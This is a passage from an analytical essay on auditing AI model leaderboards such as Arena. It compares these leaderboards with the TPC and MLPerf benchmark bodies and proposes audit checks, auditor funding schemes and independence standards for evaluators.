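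4. The company publishes the letter in a "full disclosure report", which gives the hardware, software settings, program code and prices in enough detail for a rival to repeat the test.
5. Other members have 60 days to challenge the result. An advisory board looks into any challenge, and the members decide.

The tested company chooses and pays the TPC auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The important difference is in the fourth step. Researchers in Gujarat had to pay for repeat measurements, while a TPC auditor knows that rival engineers will read the report and be eager to find a mistake. An auditor caught approving a bad result could also lose the council's certification.

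A TPC dispute from 1993 resembles the one over Llama 4 Maverick. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to do well on one of the TPC's early tests. Oracle replied, with some justification, that it had broken no written rule. The TPC then banned such "benchmark specials", and Oracle withdrew the results, as Kim Shanley recounts in *History and Overview of the TPC* (1998). An auditor could have confirmed that Oracle complied with the written specification, but only the TPC's members could change it.

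MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, relies more on competitors than on auditors to check results. It measures how fast computers train or run AI models, so it compares chips and systems rather than the models themselves. All companies submit their results, code and logs by the same deadline, before anyone sees a rival's numbers. A program checks each submission for errors, and the submitters then spend several weeks privately reviewing each other's work and filing objections. A committee of submitters settles the objections before all the results come out together.

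In its tests of how fast systems run trained models, MLPerf also audits one randomly chosen submission per round, and its committee may pick a second. Other checks are designed to catch particular tricks. In one, the tester sends the same question repeatedly, and if the system suddenly speeds up, it is probably reusing stored answers.

Peer review of this kind finds faults. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), by Vijay Reddi and colleagues, reports that in the first round of those tests, reviewers examined about 180 results in the main division and raised about 40 issues. MLPerf eventually released 166 of the results.

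The main weakness of both organisations is that vendors govern them. Vendors write the rules and decide complaints, while the buyers who rely on the results have little say. Competitors will catch a rival who breaks a rule, but they may not challenge a rule that makes all their products look better, much as Nasdaq's dealers did not challenge each other's wide price gaps. Neither system stops best-of-*N* selection, since a company can practise in private as often as it likes and enter only the tests it does well on.

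AI developers could review each other's scores on public benchmarks in the same way, provided they shared their logs. That would have helped with o3's first FrontierMath score, when outsiders had to guess how much computing power OpenAI had used. But rivals could not review the private questions without spoiling the test, and they could not repeat a result based on votes that strangers had already cast.

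### What an outsider can check at Arena

Arena has published the code that turns votes into scores and "a fraction" of its data, and says that this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. The release is useful for auditing the arithmetic. An outsider can run the code on the released votes, confirm that it does what the company's papers describe, and see how the ranking changes with a different correction for style.

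An auditor can also find out how fragile a ranking is. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Jenny Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from a released set of about 57,000 was enough to change which model came first. The top two models were nearly tied, so ranking them in the wrong order was a small error in points. But when models are that close, decisions about which votes to discard can determine which one ranks first, and outsiders do not see those decisions.

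A partial release also limits how precisely anyone can check a published score. Suppose Arena bases a model's score on 30,000 votes and releases a random tenth of them. By the formula for the standard error given earlier, the full score has an error of about 2.0 points and the outsider's estimate has one of about 6.3. Because her votes are part of the full set, the typical gap between the two scores is

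√(6.3² − 2.0²) ≈ 6 points.

The auditor could confidently call a discrepancy suspicious only if it reached about 12 points, enough to move a model three or four places at the rate seen in Cohere's experiments. If Arena did not choose the released votes at random, she could conclude even less.

An auditor could answer other questions only with Arena's internal records: how many variants a developer withdrew, how often each model appeared and why, which votes staff threw out, who the customers are, and whether they got anything extra. For FrontierMath, an auditor would need a log of who at OpenAI opened the questions. Epoch AI cannot produce that log, so the audit would need OpenAI's consent.

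### An audit Arena could manage

An audit of Arena's text ranking could cover three months and consist of six checks. No venue has adopted the sample sizes and thresholds proposed below.

| Check | What the auditor examines | Arena passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Every counted vote behind the ranking on one date, which the auditor picks afterwards | Every recalculated score is within one point of the published one and every rank matches |
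| Discarded votes | 300 drawn at random, with the models' names hidden from the reviewers | A written rule justifies every one |
| Private tests | Every model in the server logs, compared with Arena's list of tests and its customers' bills | No variant is missing from the list |
| Frequency of battles | How often each public model appeared, compared with the settings in force | No model is more than 5% away from its expected number |
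| Manual changes | Every change to listing or sampling that affected a customer's model, and 50 others | Someone recorded a reason and an approver before each change |
| Same model | 200 requests to each of the top ten models, sent through Arena and through the developer's public service | The answers differ no more than two runs of the public service do |

The auditor would check 300 discarded votes because finding no unjustified discards in a sample of that size gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 1%. If 1% of all discards were unjustified, the chance of drawing 300 without finding one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the auditor found an unjustified discard, it would review all the discards for the models involved and publish the effect on their scores.

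An auditor checking private tests has to start from the logs and the bills. With only Arena's list, the auditor could confirm that every listed test took place but could not find any that Arena left off. Bills are a useful second record because it is awkward to hide a test that someone has paid for.

Arena writes its own logs, so the auditor would also want outside evidence. Like Singh and colleagues, the auditor could run about 150 battles a day from ordinary accounts, then tell Arena at the end which votes to delete. Over 90 days that makes 13,500 battles. If the site hosts 10 million battles in that time, a hidden variant with 3,000 battles should appear about four times in the auditor's sample, and the auditor would miss it less than 2% of the time. The auditor would miss a variant with only 1,000 battles about one time in four.

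Some of Arena's present rules are too vague to audit. The auditor could easily check the promise that at least 20% of battles are between public models. But Arena also samples public models in a "typically uniform" way "with adjustments", and it removes the preliminary label after "enough" fresh votes, so an auditor could not show that it had broken either rule. Arena would first have to write down its numbers. The auditor should also be free to say that a rule is badly designed, as the exchange's auditor was.

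The audit would not show whether Arena's voters are good judges, and it could miss a favour that left no trace in the records. Interviews with staff would make such favours slightly easier to find.

An audit that took 1,000 hours at $250 an hour would cost $250,000. One such audit a year would cost about 0.25% of Arena's annualised revenue, close to the share that the New York exchange set aside. A small nonprofit could not afford that, but it could have an auditor do only the arithmetic and the private tests.

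### Choosing and paying the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for Arena to hire an auditor and promise that the fee does not depend on the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider such a promise necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still believe that a favorable report will bring more work. They want research on other ways to pay auditors to make progress by the end of 2026.

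Two proposals would pool the funding for safety assessments. Tech Policy Press has published a plan for frontier AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

Pooled funding stops any single company from punishing an auditor, but the auditor still depends on the industry. If six developers paid equal shares, each would supply about 17% of the fund. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and they suspect that AI may need a higher limit because it has so few large developers. If an industry group also held the money, the arrangement would start to resemble the TPC's.

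Combining the New York fund with the Gujarat lottery would work better for a ranking. Arena would pay for several years of audits in advance, into an account it did not control, and any money left over would pay for more auditing. An outside body, such as a university, would draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. A second firm would then repeat one of the six checks, also chosen by lot, without seeing the first firm's answer. Accounting firms routinely handle clients' secrets under confidentiality agreements, and the auditor could do the same if Arena objected to paying an outsider to read its customers' secrets.

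Safety audits are hard to staff because few people understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. Ranking audits are easier to staff, since most of the work is statistics and reading logs. The list of eligible auditors should exclude venues that compete with Arena, such as Artificial Analysis, and anyone who sells other services to Arena or to a ranked developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends borrowing from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that bars financial auditors from selling the companies they audit certain other services that could compromise their work.

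The auditor should also use its own copy of the data and its own computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but relied on someone else for computing or model access were at most partly independent.

Arena would want the right to keep some details confidential, and that right needs limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they rested on redacted material.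 Arena's auditor would need at least that much freedom, and Arena should never be able to redact the pass or fail result of any check.

### Standards for evaluators

Several groups wrote independence rules for AI evaluators in 2025 and 2026, but they were thinking of safety assessments, and none of the main sets of rules was designed for public rankings.

The most concrete proposal is AEF-1, a standard with a checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which is a network of evaluators (Transluce's *Governance*). The standard requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they freely choose their methods and how to present the results. The developer must not control the evaluator, pay must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. People should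 stand aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company under evaluation.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised AEF-1 for leaving large gaps. Its checklist covers staff who work for the developer or its competitors during the evaluation, but not those who left last month or are hoping for a job. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives METR's assessment of Anthropic as an example. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". That answer was accurate, and METR did more than the checklist required by including the job talks in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source. But a standard should not depend on evaluators volunteering such information. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

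*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that longer waiting periods restrict people's careers and make evaluators harder to recruit from a small pool. Disclosing recent jobs and current job talks, by contrast, has almost no downside.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. OpenAI could in principle control the evaluator of an Anthropic model, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares that OpenAI held. This gap would mostly disappear for a ranking, because every ranked developer is under evaluation. Kaggle could not meet the condition while Google's models were in its Game Arena. Scale AI could meet it only if a 49% non-voting stake did not count as financial control. A ranking venue could fill in the checklist, but it was written for evaluations of particular systems and does not cover private variants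 or how often each model appears.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) says that evaluators who work inside AI companies should not be owned or governed by those companies, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis and the chief executive of Vals AI, another company that ranks models, both signed it in a personal capacity. If the letter's terms applied to rankings, Arena would fail them, and Artificial Analysis might too, because both sell services to developers. The letter does not cover rankings, so signing it was not inconsistent, but it shows how much stricter expectations are for safety work than for rankings.

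*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage directs, goes further than AEF-1. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, people would have to wait before moving between audit firms and developers, and a public register would list auditors' ties. A new body would inspect the auditors, as an American board created after the Enron scandal does for accountants. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that could become auditors, including METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in the market they describe, though the restrictions would apply to them too. The audits would verify developers' claims about safety and security, but not a claim to have the best model at mathematics.

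In the European Union, developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management. The commitments apply to the developer, so a leaderboard has no duties under the code, even if the developer quotes its scores. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should qualify, and it also covers only models with systemic risk.

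Developers have started to set their own terms for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company's evaluators should not hold its shares and announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic still decides whom to invite. A ranking venue depends less on invitations than a safety evaluator does, because it can test any public model without one. It could also bring in an auditor without asking any developer.
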